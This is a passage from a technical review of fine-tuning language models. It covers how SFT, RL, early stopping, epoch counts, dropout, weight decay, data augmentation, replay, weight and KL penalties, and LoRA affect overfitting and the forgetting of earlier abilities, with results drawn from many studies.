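RL also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers. *RL's Razor* separates the effects of the two differences by comparing four methods on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full RL did. A method that learned from wrong answers, but took none of its answers from the model being trained, preserved them about as poorly as SFT did.

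### Testing the KL rule

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL caused less forgetting, using four Llama and Qwen models and three target tasks. The contrast was largest on an arithmetic puzzle, where SFT raised the score of an 8-billion-weight Llama by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. RL raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no drop in that average. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. On instruction-following, though, SFT improved the same Llama more than RL did, while causing far more forgetting.

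Their support for the KL rule was weaker. RL had the smallest KL divergences and the least forgetting, but the correlation across all their runs was only 0.52, so KL divergence accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Pooling different tasks may have hidden part of the relationship. A small Llama had a KL divergence of 70.6 after RL on the arithmetic puzzle and lost nothing, while a small Qwen had a divergence of only 3.0 after SFT on MMLU questions and lost 14 points. But the rule also failed within single tasks. After another SFT run on the same MMLU questions, Qwen's KL divergence was three times as large, but it lost slightly less.

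The run with a divergence of 3.0 raises another problem for *RL's Razor*. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on correct answers that it had written itself before training. According to the filtering argument, those answers come from the closest always-correct distribution, so they should have caused little forgetting, like the closest labels in the digit experiment. The small Llama lost 34.6 points with the same method, against 0.3 with RL, and ended up much further from its base model.

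One possible reason is overfitting. Each prompt had at most five such answers, and the models were trained on them twice at a fairly high learning rate. They may have learned quirks of those answers and moved away from the distribution that produced them. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch, forgetting was mild or absent. That fits overfitting, but new answers also keep the training data close to the model's own distribution as it changes, so the experiment can't show which effect reduced forgetting.

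*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* reports still more mixed results. For two models trained on the invented news, KL divergence had correlations of 0.22 to 0.54 with forgetting. For the same models trained on biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. But each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and these results neither confirm nor refute the rule.

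The same experiments show why a single distance can't predict how every ability will change. Fine-tuning mainly damaged instruction-following, maths and code, which developers had strengthened after the original pretraining. In each of four models, the abilities that had gained most from that earlier training tended to lose most during fine-tuning. Some other scores rose. After fine-tuning on the news, Qwen3-8B improved from 47.4 to 53.9 per cent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, closer to its level before the earlier training.

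On-policy training doesn't always protect old abilities either. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents a model as a mixture of an old and a new distribution, and proves that giving the old distribution zero weight optimizes the SFT objective on new data alone. In simulations of a similar mixture, Chen and colleagues found that RL shifted the new part towards the target and left the old part largely intact. But RL also began to cause forgetting when the target was far from the model's starting point. This can happen in practice too, as in the RL run where Jin and colleagues saw Qwen's safety score collapse.

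### One explanation or several?

These findings fit the curvature formula, in which forgetting depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the pretraining loss curves in that direction. A high learning rate during fine-tuning can move the weights farther than the task requires. A sharper base model forgets more when its weights move the same distance, and on-policy training tends to find a solution closer to the base model.

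The KL divergence on the new task fits in too. For small changes in the weights, it is approximately

½ · ΔᵀFΔ,

where F describes how sensitive the model's predictions on the new task are to changes in each direction. Forgetting has the same form, with the curvature of the pretraining loss in place of F. Both matrices stay the same when different methods train one base model on one task, so runs with a larger KL divergence will usually forget more. A new task changes F, and a new base model changes both. This could explain why KL divergence predicted forgetting well in the digit experiment but poorly across the different tasks that Chen and colleagues pooled.

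Real fine-tuning doesn't follow the formula closely enough for one cause to explain all the differences in forgetting. In the digit experiment, one of the rejected measures weighted each parameter's change by the parameter's estimated importance to the old task. This is close to what the formula prescribes, but the measure explained only 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The changes may have been too large for an approximation that assumes small ones.

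All of these proposed causes have some support from intervention, but the mechanisms behind them depend more on correlation.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What they held equal | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fine-tuning rate | The learning rate | Training loss | Whether rotated representations cause the lost abilities |
| Long pretraining | The number of pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning rate | Why longer training makes models fragile |
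| Sharp base model | The pretraining algorithm, peak rate and length of decay | Held-out loss on the target data | How much of the benefit comes from lower curvature |
| Distant training answers | Whether the model wrote its own answers | Target score, at least roughly | Whether KL divergence governs forgetting in language models |

The size of RL's advantage is the least settled point, because it depends on how well researchers tuned SFT. Joshi and colleagues point out that some studies use one fixed recipe or choose the learning rate only for its performance on the new task. They argue for tuning every method both to learn the new task and to preserve old abilities. *RL's Razor* compared many settings, but the lowest SFT learning rate in its language-model experiments was 0.00001. Chen and colleagues compared that rate with one ten times higher for SFT on a model's own answers. The lower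 rate caused less forgetting but couldn't match the higher rate's score on the target task, even with more epochs. Watts and colleagues tested their flatter base models only with SFT, so it is unknown whether RL would keep its advantage if both methods started from a flatter model.

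## When should training stop, and what else reduces overfitting?

Developers can also limit how far fine-tuning moves a model by ending it sooner. The usual rule, early stopping, ends training when the held-out loss stops improving. This reduces overfitting as measured by that loss, but in several recent experiments models kept getting better at their tasks long after the loss began rising.

### Early stopping

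Developers who use early stopping measure the held-out loss at intervals, stop training once the loss hasn't improved for several measurements in a row, and go back to the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose the training loss is shaped like a bowl and each step moves the weights downhill. In a direction where the bowl has curvature λ, a model with learning rate η has covered this fraction of the distance to the bottom after t steps:

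1 − (1 − ηλ)^t.

Patterns that many training examples share tend to make the bowl steep, while quirks of a few examples tend to leave it shallow. If ηλ is 0.1 for a shared pattern and 0.001 for a quirk, then after 50 steps the model has learned over 99 per cent of the pattern and 5 per cent of the quirk. After 1,000 steps, it has learned 63 per cent of the quirk.

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so stopping early also keeps the weights close to them. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) uses this to explain why a few epochs are often enough. A good base model is already close to the target, and the errors from changing it accumulate with every epoch.

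Shorter training usually reduces forgetting too, but early stopping doesn't check for it. In the scaling-law experiments of Bethune and colleagues, the models had already forgotten a good deal when held-out loss reached its minimum.

*GradES* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) stops training each weight matrix once its gradients barely change, which avoids the computation needed to measure held-out loss. Training finished 1.57 to 7.22 times as fast, and average accuracy on language tasks was 1.2 per cent higher. But a matrix can fit quirks of the training data while its gradients are still changing, so this method checks for overfitting less directly than measuring held-out loss does.

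### Two epochs or 128?

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of Baseten, tests early stopping on four tasks from Baseten's customers. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples of each task, for one, two, four or eight epochs. Each length was a separate run with a complete learning-rate schedule. The held-out loss was lowest by about two epochs in every configuration, though they didn't try three. By eight epochs it had risen by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks. But the models' scores on the tasks held steady or rose through eight epochs.

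Those scores aren't independent of the training data. A model drafted each training answer and revised it until it passed the customer's own evaluation. O'Neill and colleagues then used the same evaluation to score the fine-tuned models. A model that imitates its training answers more and more closely will probably keep passing, even if an independent judge would see no improvement.

On IFEval, used as an outside check, scores fell with more epochs in about half of the configurations. The steepest falls were on the instruction-heavy tasks, such as the support task described earlier, where Qwen3-8B's score more than halved between two and eight epochs. LoRA did not protect against these falls. After eight epochs, training on one task had also lowered the models' scores on the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. O'Neill and colleagues therefore recommend about two epochs, mainly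 to preserve general abilities.

Kopiczko and colleagues recommend far more repetition. They compared runs with the same number of training steps, so runs with more epochs used fewer distinct examples. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on their three tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
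| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo's score levelled off, but Qwen3-4B's peaked at eight epochs and had fallen by more than half by 128. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping once the model correctly predicts nearly every token in its training examples. That would be slightly too late for Qwen3-4B, which scored highest when it predicted 96 per cent of tokens correctly and had already declined at 99.9 per cent.

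Part of the gain, as noted earlier, came from models learning to finish their answers. A breakdown of Olmo's answers to the science questions shows how much this matters. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so

score = share of answers finished × accuracy among finished answers.

After one epoch, the model finished 30.8 per cent of its answers and got 43.0 per cent of those right, for a score of 13.3 per cent. After 16 epochs, it finished 98.6 per cent and got 40.6 per cent of those right, for a score of 40.0 per cent. The score tripled even though accuracy among finished answers fell slightly. The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because a model that finishes less than a third of the time probably finishes on easier questions. A higher token limit might not have helped much, since the limit was already 30,000 tokens and no training example was longer than 10,000.

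### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that repetition raised the held-out loss, but the task score did not fall in either study when the loss first began to rise. Their results differ on how repetition affected abilities the model already had. O'Neill and colleagues saw instruction-following decline with more epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues compared repeated training on 200 examples with single passes over larger datasets, and found that repeated training lowered MMLU scores less for the same number of steps.

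Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

| | Customer tasks | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more epochs on the number of steps | Rises in proportion | None |
| Model before fine-tuning | Scores 0.78 on IFEval (Qwen3-8B) | No instruction tuning yet |
| Training data | One narrow task per model | Maths, code, instruction-following and conversation |
| Test of old abilities | IFEval, which requires written answers | MMLU, scored from the probabilities of the options |

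The number of steps is probably the most important factor, since eight epochs on the same examples take four times as many steps as two. A result from O'Neill and colleagues suggests that repetition isn't the whole cause of the fall on IFEval. They trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs, once with the usual learning rate decay and once without lowering the learning rate. The held-out loss was about the same (0.14 with decay and 0.13 without), but the IFEval score was 0.39 with decay and 0.15 without. Both runs repeated the examples equally, so the learning rate must account for the difference, although this was a single comparison.

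In their matched comparisons, described earlier, fresh examples gave a lower held-out loss than repeated ones. But their evidence that fresh examples also preserve instruction-following comes from comparing one epoch with four, which again changes the number of training steps.

The choice of test also matters, because a model can answer MMLU questions correctly and still fail to reply in exactly three paragraphs when asked. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't report scores on IFEval, which tests instruction-following. Their starting models had no instruction tuning, so the models may have had little of that ability to lose.

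So much repetition probably helped with reasoning because the model has to learn to sustain an argument over thousands of tokens and then stop, but already has most of the knowledge it needs from pretraining. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, also found some repetition useful. In most of their maths experiments, two epochs on half of the examples beat one epoch on all of them. This result supports training for a second epoch, but it is little evidence that a hundredth would help.

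### What a rising held-out loss shows

A held-out loss can rise while a model gets more answers right, because loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example tests its letter-sorting model on 100 held-out letters. At epoch 2, the model sorts 80 correctly, giving the right department a probability of 0.7 each time. On the other 20, it gives the right department 0.2. The average loss is 0.61. At epoch 8, it sorts 84 correctly, giving the right department 0.99 each time, but on the other 16 it gives the right department only 0.001. The average loss rises to 1.11.

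A real classifier can keep getting better at choosing the right class after its held-out loss starts to rise. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, to help choose which language model should handle a request. Across 20 seeds, the held-out loss was lowest at epochs 4 to 5, but a score based on correct classifications improved slightly until it levelled off at epochs 7 to 12. The developers corrected the overconfident probabilities afterwards. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports the same effect in ordinary language models during pretraining. Answers to multiple-choice questions depend only on which option the model rates most likely, and the gap between the right option and the others kept widening after the held-out loss had started to rise.

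A further reason applies to long answers. A maths problem can have many correct solutions, but the held-out loss measures how well the model predicts the one in the answer key. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 100,000 maths examples. Between epochs 3 and 10, its loss on the reference solutions to the GSM8K test rose by about 1.5, so the model gave each token, on average, less than a quarter of the probability it had given before. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 75.6 to 76.4 per cent.

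But Ruan and colleagues found that the later model did worse in other ways. On six tests less like the training data, the average score fell from 60.2 to 58.1 per cent. Part of that fall is doubtful, because on one of the tests, which was multiple-choice, both versions scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Without that test, the fall is 1.2 points. The later model also scored lower on GSM8K when the researchers added a harmless opening sentence to its answers, averaging 72.4 per cent against 74.1 for the epoch-3 model. Its answers were also less varied, and with three or more attempts at each question, the epoch-3 model was more likely to get at least one right.

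Variety in a model's answers matters if RL comes next, since RL can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths solutions for different numbers of epochs and then trained them all with RL. Models fine-tuned for eight epochs scored higher than those fine-tuned for two before RL, but lower after it. Held-out loss predicted the models' ranking after RL better than their scores before RL did, with rank correlations of 0.94 against 0.75 for Llama and 0.90 against 0.78 for a 12-billion-weight Mistral model. Held-out loss can only be used to rank models fine-tuned on the same dataset, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. It also didn't help with Qwen3 models, which ended up at a similar level after RL whatever their earlier training.

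Even a small rise in held-out loss may matter when RL follows fine-tuning. *SignalReasoner* (2026) describes fine-tuning models with 3 billion weights on problems in wireless communications. The held-out loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose to 0.71, and the final checkpoint was a noticeably worse starting point for RL than an earlier one. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* similarly concludes from the wider literature that several epochs help when SFT is the last stage of training but may be too many when RL follows.

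A rising held-out loss therefore shows that the model has become worse at predicting new examples from the target source, usually because it is overconfident. It is also a reason to suspect that the model will do worse on unfamiliar questions and benefit less from later training. It doesn't show that the model gets fewer answers right, and it isn't evidence for or against forgetting.

Held-out loss is still useful for choosing other settings, such as learning rate and batch size. O'Neill and colleagues varied both in one-epoch runs and found that runs with lower held-out loss generally scored better on the task, with average rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. No example repeats in a single epoch, so differences in loss probably reflect how much each model learned rather than how overconfident it became.

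A developer who needs trustworthy probabilities should normally stop training near the lowest held-out loss, but one who needs only correct answers can train longer, as long as scores do not fall on the task, on a test whose data differ from the training data, or on old abilities. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports training models to act in text-based household and science simulations for 10 and 30 epochs, because their success rates often kept rising after the held-out loss had started to rise. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), accuracy on physics problems also kept improving after the loss began to rise, but ten epochs were no better than five.

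Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a checkpoint from a LoRA run: by lowest held-out loss and by highest held-out accuracy. Epoch 2 had the lowest loss and scored 51.7 per cent on tests like the training data and 70.6 on less similar ones. Epoch 9 had the highest accuracy and scored 53.0 and 67.9. The researchers suggest choosing the most accurate checkpoint among those whose loss is still acceptable, though they leave developers to judge what is acceptable. Averaging two checkpoints may be better still. In their main experiment, a model using the average of the weights from epochs 3 and 10 scored 78.5 per cent on GSM8K and 61.4 on the less similar tests, beating both original checkpoints.

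### Dropout

Dropout makes overfitting less likely by switching off a random selection of a network's units each time it processes a training example. Common settings switch off about half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs. Because no unit can rely on particular others being present, it is harder for the network to memorize an example through one specific combination of units. After training, every unit stays on, and the software scales the weights down to compensate.

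The classic evidence on dropout and forgetting comes from *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013), in which Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on one task and then on another. One pair of tasks used the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in two ways. Another used reviews of two kinds of Amazon product, and a third used reviews for one task and digits for the other. They tried four types of hidden unit, each with and without dropout, and tested 25 random choices of settings for each combination.

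Dropout gave the best results on all three pairs of tasks, for learning the new task, remembering the old one and the trade-off between the two. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected this was because dropout works best in larger networks, which have more room for both tasks. In a preliminary test on digits, the best network with dropout had 56 per cent more weights than the best one without. But size can't be the whole explanation, because when the tasks were reviews and digits, the best network was usually smaller with dropout, and dropout still reduced forgetting.

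Their stopping rule also helped protect the old task. They trained on the new task until the combined error on held-out examples from both tasks stopped improving. This is an easy change to ordinary early stopping, and it would make the decision to stop depend partly on forgetting.

Dropout's effect on a modern language model is less clear. Goodfellow and colleagues used it while training their networks on both the old task and the new one. Developers who add it only for fine-tuning may be applying it to a model that was never trained with missing units. There is little recent evidence about dropout in fine-tuning. It prevented less forgetting than Mixout did in the small digit-reading network described earlier. O'Neill and colleagues set dropout to zero when they compared LoRA settings, so their results can't show whether it would have delayed overfitting.

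### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step. Large weights let a network respond sharply to small details of its input, so keeping them small favours smoother rules that are more likely to hold for new examples. In AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models, a weight θ changes by

−η · (u + λθ),

where η is the learning rate, u is the step that Adam would take anyway and λ is the strength of the decay. If u were zero, each step would multiply the weight by 1 − ηλ.

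Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero, rather than towards its value in the base model. A weight that matters for an old ability but not for the target task would slowly shrink, with nothing in the target data to restore it. In principle, weight decay could therefore cause forgetting even while it reduces overfitting.

In practice, weight decay usually shrinks weights very little. With full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00003, near the best value that O'Neill and colleagues found, and a typical λ of 0.1, a thousand steps would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by 0.3 per cent. That is unlikely to cause much forgetting or prevent much overfitting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports that weight decay had only a small and noisy effect on fine-tuning loss, and cites earlier work in which it helped when pretraining data were scarce but not in continued pretraining.

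With LoRA, weight decay does pull towards the base model, because it acts only on the small added matrices, and shrinking those to zero would leave the base model. It should therefore, if anything, reduce forgetting. The best LoRA learning rate was also much higher, at 0.001. Over a thousand steps at that rate, the same λ would shrink each added matrix by about 10 per cent and their product by about 18 per cent, if training on the data did not counteract the decay. These figures are calculated from the formula, and it would take an experiment to show how much the effect matters.

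Weight decay has clearer benefits during pretraining. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, the stronger decay that improved scores after fine-tuning also steadily narrowed the gap between training and held-out loss in pretraining.

### New examples, or new versions of old ones

Fresh data is the most direct remedy for overfitting. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights for one epoch. Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the held-out loss by about 20 per cent on a property-leasing task and 8 per cent on a security task. The percentage reductions were similar at all three model sizes.

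When new examples are too expensive, developers can make altered versions of the ones they have, which is called data augmentation. For example, they can mirror a photograph of a cat, which still shows a cat, or add a second correct solution to a maths problem. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested several kinds of alteration on language models with 150 million weights and little training text. The model trained without augmentation averaged 41.0 per cent on five benchmarks, and every model trained with it scored higher. These models were being pretrained, however, so they had no earlier abilities to forget.

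Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, tested a form of augmentation in fine-tuning. He used LoRA to train three copies of a Qwen model with 9 billion weights on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems, with the same number of steps for each copy. He trained the first copy on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions once each. He trained the third on the same 579 problems as the first, as many times, but with a different correct solution each time. He then trained each copy further on everyday instructions unrelated to maths, either for one epoch or in a short stage at three times the learning rate. The table gives the percentage of held-out maths problems each copy solved when made to reason before answering.

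| Training solutions | Before further training | After one epoch of instructions | After the harsher stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579, about eight times each | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| 4,480, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| New solutions to the same 579 problems | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

The repeated solutions did no visible harm until the next stage of training. The third copy trained on as few problems as the first and kept its accuracy, so the damage came from repeating the same text, not from having too few problems. Sheikh repeated the experiment and found an effect in the same direction each time, but the extra loss in the harsher stage ranged from about 13 to 61 points. Five steps of further reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the model had not forgotten how to reason. Merging the LoRA matrices into the model and starting a new set also prevented the damage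 from one epoch of training on instructions, but not all of the damage in the harsher stage.

These models could already solve about 95 per cent of the problems before any fine-tuning. When Sheikh taught a skill the model lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, repetition mostly hindered learning. The copy trained on repeated solutions solved 37.9 per cent of new problems, against 66.3 per cent for the copy trained on each solution once. The copy trained on new solutions to the same problems fell in between, and it lost the most in a later stage of training, so varied solutions don't protect every kind of skill.

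Altered examples also have to differ enough from the originals. *MeMo* (2026), which describes training models to store information from documents, reports that accuracy for most models peaked at epoch 2 and then improved little or fell slightly. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because much of the generated text repeated the same wording. Making the variations in advance also helps little if the model sees all of them many times. Ruan and colleagues used a dataset generated from existing maths problems, and ten passes over it were enough to produce the overconfidence described above.

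The effect of fresh data on forgetting depends on what the data are and how long the model trains on them. With a larger target dataset, the model can usually train longer before the held-out loss starts to rise, and the scaling laws discussed earlier predict more forgetting from the longer run. The MMLU results of Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fresh data can increase forgetting even when the number of steps is equal.

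Sheikh's experiment suggests the opposite. He measured how much less likely the base model's own solutions became after fine-tuning, which is one gauge of how far a model has moved from its starting point. The copy trained on repeated solutions gave each token in those solutions about 10 per cent less probability than the base model had, while the other two copies had hardly changed. But all his training solutions came from the base model, so each fresh one was another sample of what the model already did. Fresh solutions from a different model, like those Kopiczko and colleagues used, can keep moving the model away from its starting point.

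## What reduces forgetting, and what does it cost?

The remedies for overfitting in the last section change the target data or the length of the run, but a remedy for forgetting has to preserve behaviour that the target data don't cover. Developers can add old data, penalise changes to the model, restrict which changes training can make, or undo part of the change afterwards.

### Replay

In the scaling-law experiments described earlier, 1 per cent replay removed most of the forgetting on some kinds of text. Suhas Kotha and Percy Liang found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can also improve performance on the target task. Developers usually expect it to do the opposite, because it uses training steps on something else.

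They pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. They first found the best learning rate and number of epochs without replay, then added replay and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same. They estimated that, without replay, reaching the same held-out loss would take 1.87 times as much fine-tuning data for instructions, 1.49 times as much for maths and 1.09 times as much for code.

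The benefit also appeared in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Mixing general instructions into a small set of web-navigation demonstrations improved accuracy by up to 4.5 per cent, from a baseline of 32.9. This worked better than mixing in demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset. Replay helped most when the target data were unlike anything in pretraining. It no longer helped when the researchers moved three quarters of the code data into pretraining.

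Kotha and Liang offer two hypotheses. One is that replay helps the model through the start of fine-tuning, when the training loss jumps for a few steps before falling below its starting point. Replay may shrink this jump by making the change of data less abrupt, and it adds steps in which the model can recover. They call this hypothesis relatively vague, and one of their own observations counts against it, since higher learning rates made the jump larger but still gave a lower final loss.

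The other hypothesis is overfitting to a small sample, which they illustrate with linear regression. A pretrained model has 400 weights, and the target task needs slightly different ones. Fine-tuning estimates the correction to the weights from noisy examples. With fewer than 400 examples, many corrections fit them perfectly, and the one that training finds also fits the noise. That correction can be so far off that the model does worse than guessing. The right correction is close to zero for replayed examples, so adding them moves the fine-tuned weights closer to the pretrained ones.

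Neither explanation requires the target task to depend on old abilities, so replay can raise the target score even when forgetting had not lowered it.

In the regression, a direct penalty on the size of the correction worked better than replay. Kotha and Liang suggest weight decay as the natural counterpart in a language model, where it helped much less than replay did. However, unlike the regression penalty, weight decay doesn't pull the model towards its pretrained weights.

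Replay requires more computation. If a share ρ of the fine-tuning steps goes to replay and the amount of target training stays fixed, the run needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps. This means 11 per cent more steps at 10 per cent replay and twice as many at 50 per cent.

Kotha and Liang drew fresh web text throughout, but many developers have only a small store of old examples. The number of passes through the store is

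ρ/(1 − ρ) × (target tokens × epochs) / (tokens in the store).

In four epochs on 10 million target tokens with 10 per cent replay, the model would see a store of 200,000 tokens about 22 times. It can then overfit the store, as Bethune and colleagues saw when they limited their replay text. The loss on the stored examples would be very low while other old abilities declined, so developers should keep some old data out of the store and test on that.

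Choosing what to replay can make a limited store more useful. In *MSSR*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) estimate how well a model remembers each stored example, replay the least remembered ones more often, and lengthen the gaps between replays as training goes on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions and then on two maths datasets. The model's average score over three tests was 52.1 per cent without replay, 52.8 with replay at fixed intervals and 54.5 with their method. The gains were similar for a Mistral and a Llama model. Their method also concentrates repetition on a few examples, which is another reason to test on old data outside the store.

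When the original data are secret, developers can generate replay text with the base model, or combine generated text with whatever has been published. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, took the second approach with Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. He fine-tuned it on Welsh, British culture and using a computer terminal, with replay making up about 22 per cent of the examples. Its score on a 400-question Welsh knowledge test rose from 56.0 to 61.3 per cent, and its scores on IFEval and GSM8K held steady or rose slightly. These results can't be attributed to replay alone, because Drayson also used LoRA, a low learning rate and a single epoch.

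### Penalties for leaving the base model

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds a penalty to the target loss for changing weights that matter to the old task:

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)².

Here θ₀ᵢ is the base model's value for weight i, and λ sets the overall strength. Fᵢ, the Fisher weight, estimates how much the old predictions depend on that weight:

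Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²].

The average is over old inputs x and the model's answers y, and the slope is taken at the base model's weights. If a small change to a weight hardly affects those answers, its Fisher weight is near zero and fine-tuning can change it freely.

Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, explain the reasoning behind the penalty. The most probable weights θ given both datasets maximise log p(B|θ) + log p(θ|A), where A is the old data and B the new. Nobody can compute the second term exactly for a large network, so the method approximates it with a quadratic function centred on the base model's weights. The Fisher weights set how steeply this function curves in each direction.

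A model with two weights shows why this can work better than an equal penalty on every weight. Suppose that increasing the weights by a and b gives a target loss of ½(a + b − 1)², which is lowest when the increases total 1. Suppose the old task is nine times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, so that its loss rises by ½(9a² + b²).

| | Increase in first weight | Increase in second weight | Target loss | Rise in old loss |
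|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Equal penalty, strength 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.003 | 1.05 |
| Fisher-weighted penalty, strength 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.003 | 0.38 |

Both penalties leave the same small target loss, but the Fisher-weighted one causes about a third as much forgetting because it moves most of the learning to the weight that the old task hardly uses. If the target task had depended only on the first weight, neither penalty could have avoided the conflict between the two tasks. The example also favors the method because each weight's effect on the old loss is independent of the other's. In a real network these effects interact, and one Fisher weight per parameter can't represent those interactions.

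Estimating the penalty's Fisher weights requires old data or a good substitute, but a small amount may be enough. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar penalty to LoRA's added matrices. Estimating importance from a single batch of old data reduced forgetting about as much as using a larger sample, but the model learned the target task better with the larger sample.

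A KL penalty acts on the model's outputs instead of its weights:

L_B(θ) + β · E_x[ KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π_θ(·|x)) ].

Penalizing differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the base model's lets the weights change by any amount, provided the predictions stay roughly the same on the prompts where they are compared. For small weight changes, this is close to elastic weight consolidation with the interactions between weights included. It takes extra computation to run the base model alongside the one in training.

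The effect of an output penalty depends heavily on the prompts it is applied to. *Local Support Learning* (2026) describes Learning without Forgetting, a 2017 method that applies an output penalty using only the fine-tuning data. This avoids the need for old data, but it discourages change on the prompts where the model is supposed to change, and protects behaviour elsewhere only indirectly. Marek and colleagues instead applied their penalty to general text, which almost eliminated forgetting when their model learned Verilog.

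Simple penalties reduced forgetting in two studies, but in one of them the model also learned less of the new material. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.5 per cent on questions about them and lowered the average of four general benchmarks by 9.6 points. Penalising all weight changes equally gave the same score on the questions, and the benchmark average fell by only 5.4 points. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean text. Both an equal weight penalty and a KL penalty preserved old abilities, but the model learned less Korean. The results probably differ because a model can learn the answers to a few thousand questions about fictional people while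 staying closer to the base model than it can when learning a language.

Any of these penalties should also reduce overfitting, for the same reason as in the regression example. If the penalty is too strong, the model underfits.

### LoRA

LoRA limits the number of independent directions in which each weight matrix can change, but not the size of the change, so it is not guaranteed to reduce forgetting.

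LoRA's reputation for reducing forgetting comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on code and on maths. They measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the model's average accuracy on these tests was 0.545 with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with LoRA at rank 256. But the model learned more with full fine-tuning, solving 26.3 per cent of programming problems, compared with 22.4 per cent with LoRA.

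In their other experiments, when the training data was programming questions with answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the target task and still forgot less. With maths questions, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. LoRA also preserved old abilities better than dropout or weight decay did, and its solutions to programming problems were more varied.

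Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, explain how a low-rank change can still cause a lot of forgetting. A standard decomposition breaks a weight matrix into directions, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing directions, while LoRA often added strong new ones unlike any of the originals, which the researchers call "intruder dimensions". Weakening these after training greatly lowered the loss on pretraining data and barely affected the target task, so they were a cause of the forgetting.

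In these experiments, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal target accuracy. With some learning rates and scaling factors it forgot more, though its target accuracy was almost the same. When the researchers trained a model on several tasks in turn, intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA tended to forget the earlier tasks more than full fine-tuning did.

Later comparisons are just as divided. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several language tasks in turn and lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning, but only 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5 per cent compared with 64.5 per cent for full fine-tuning, because the model had learned less in the first place.

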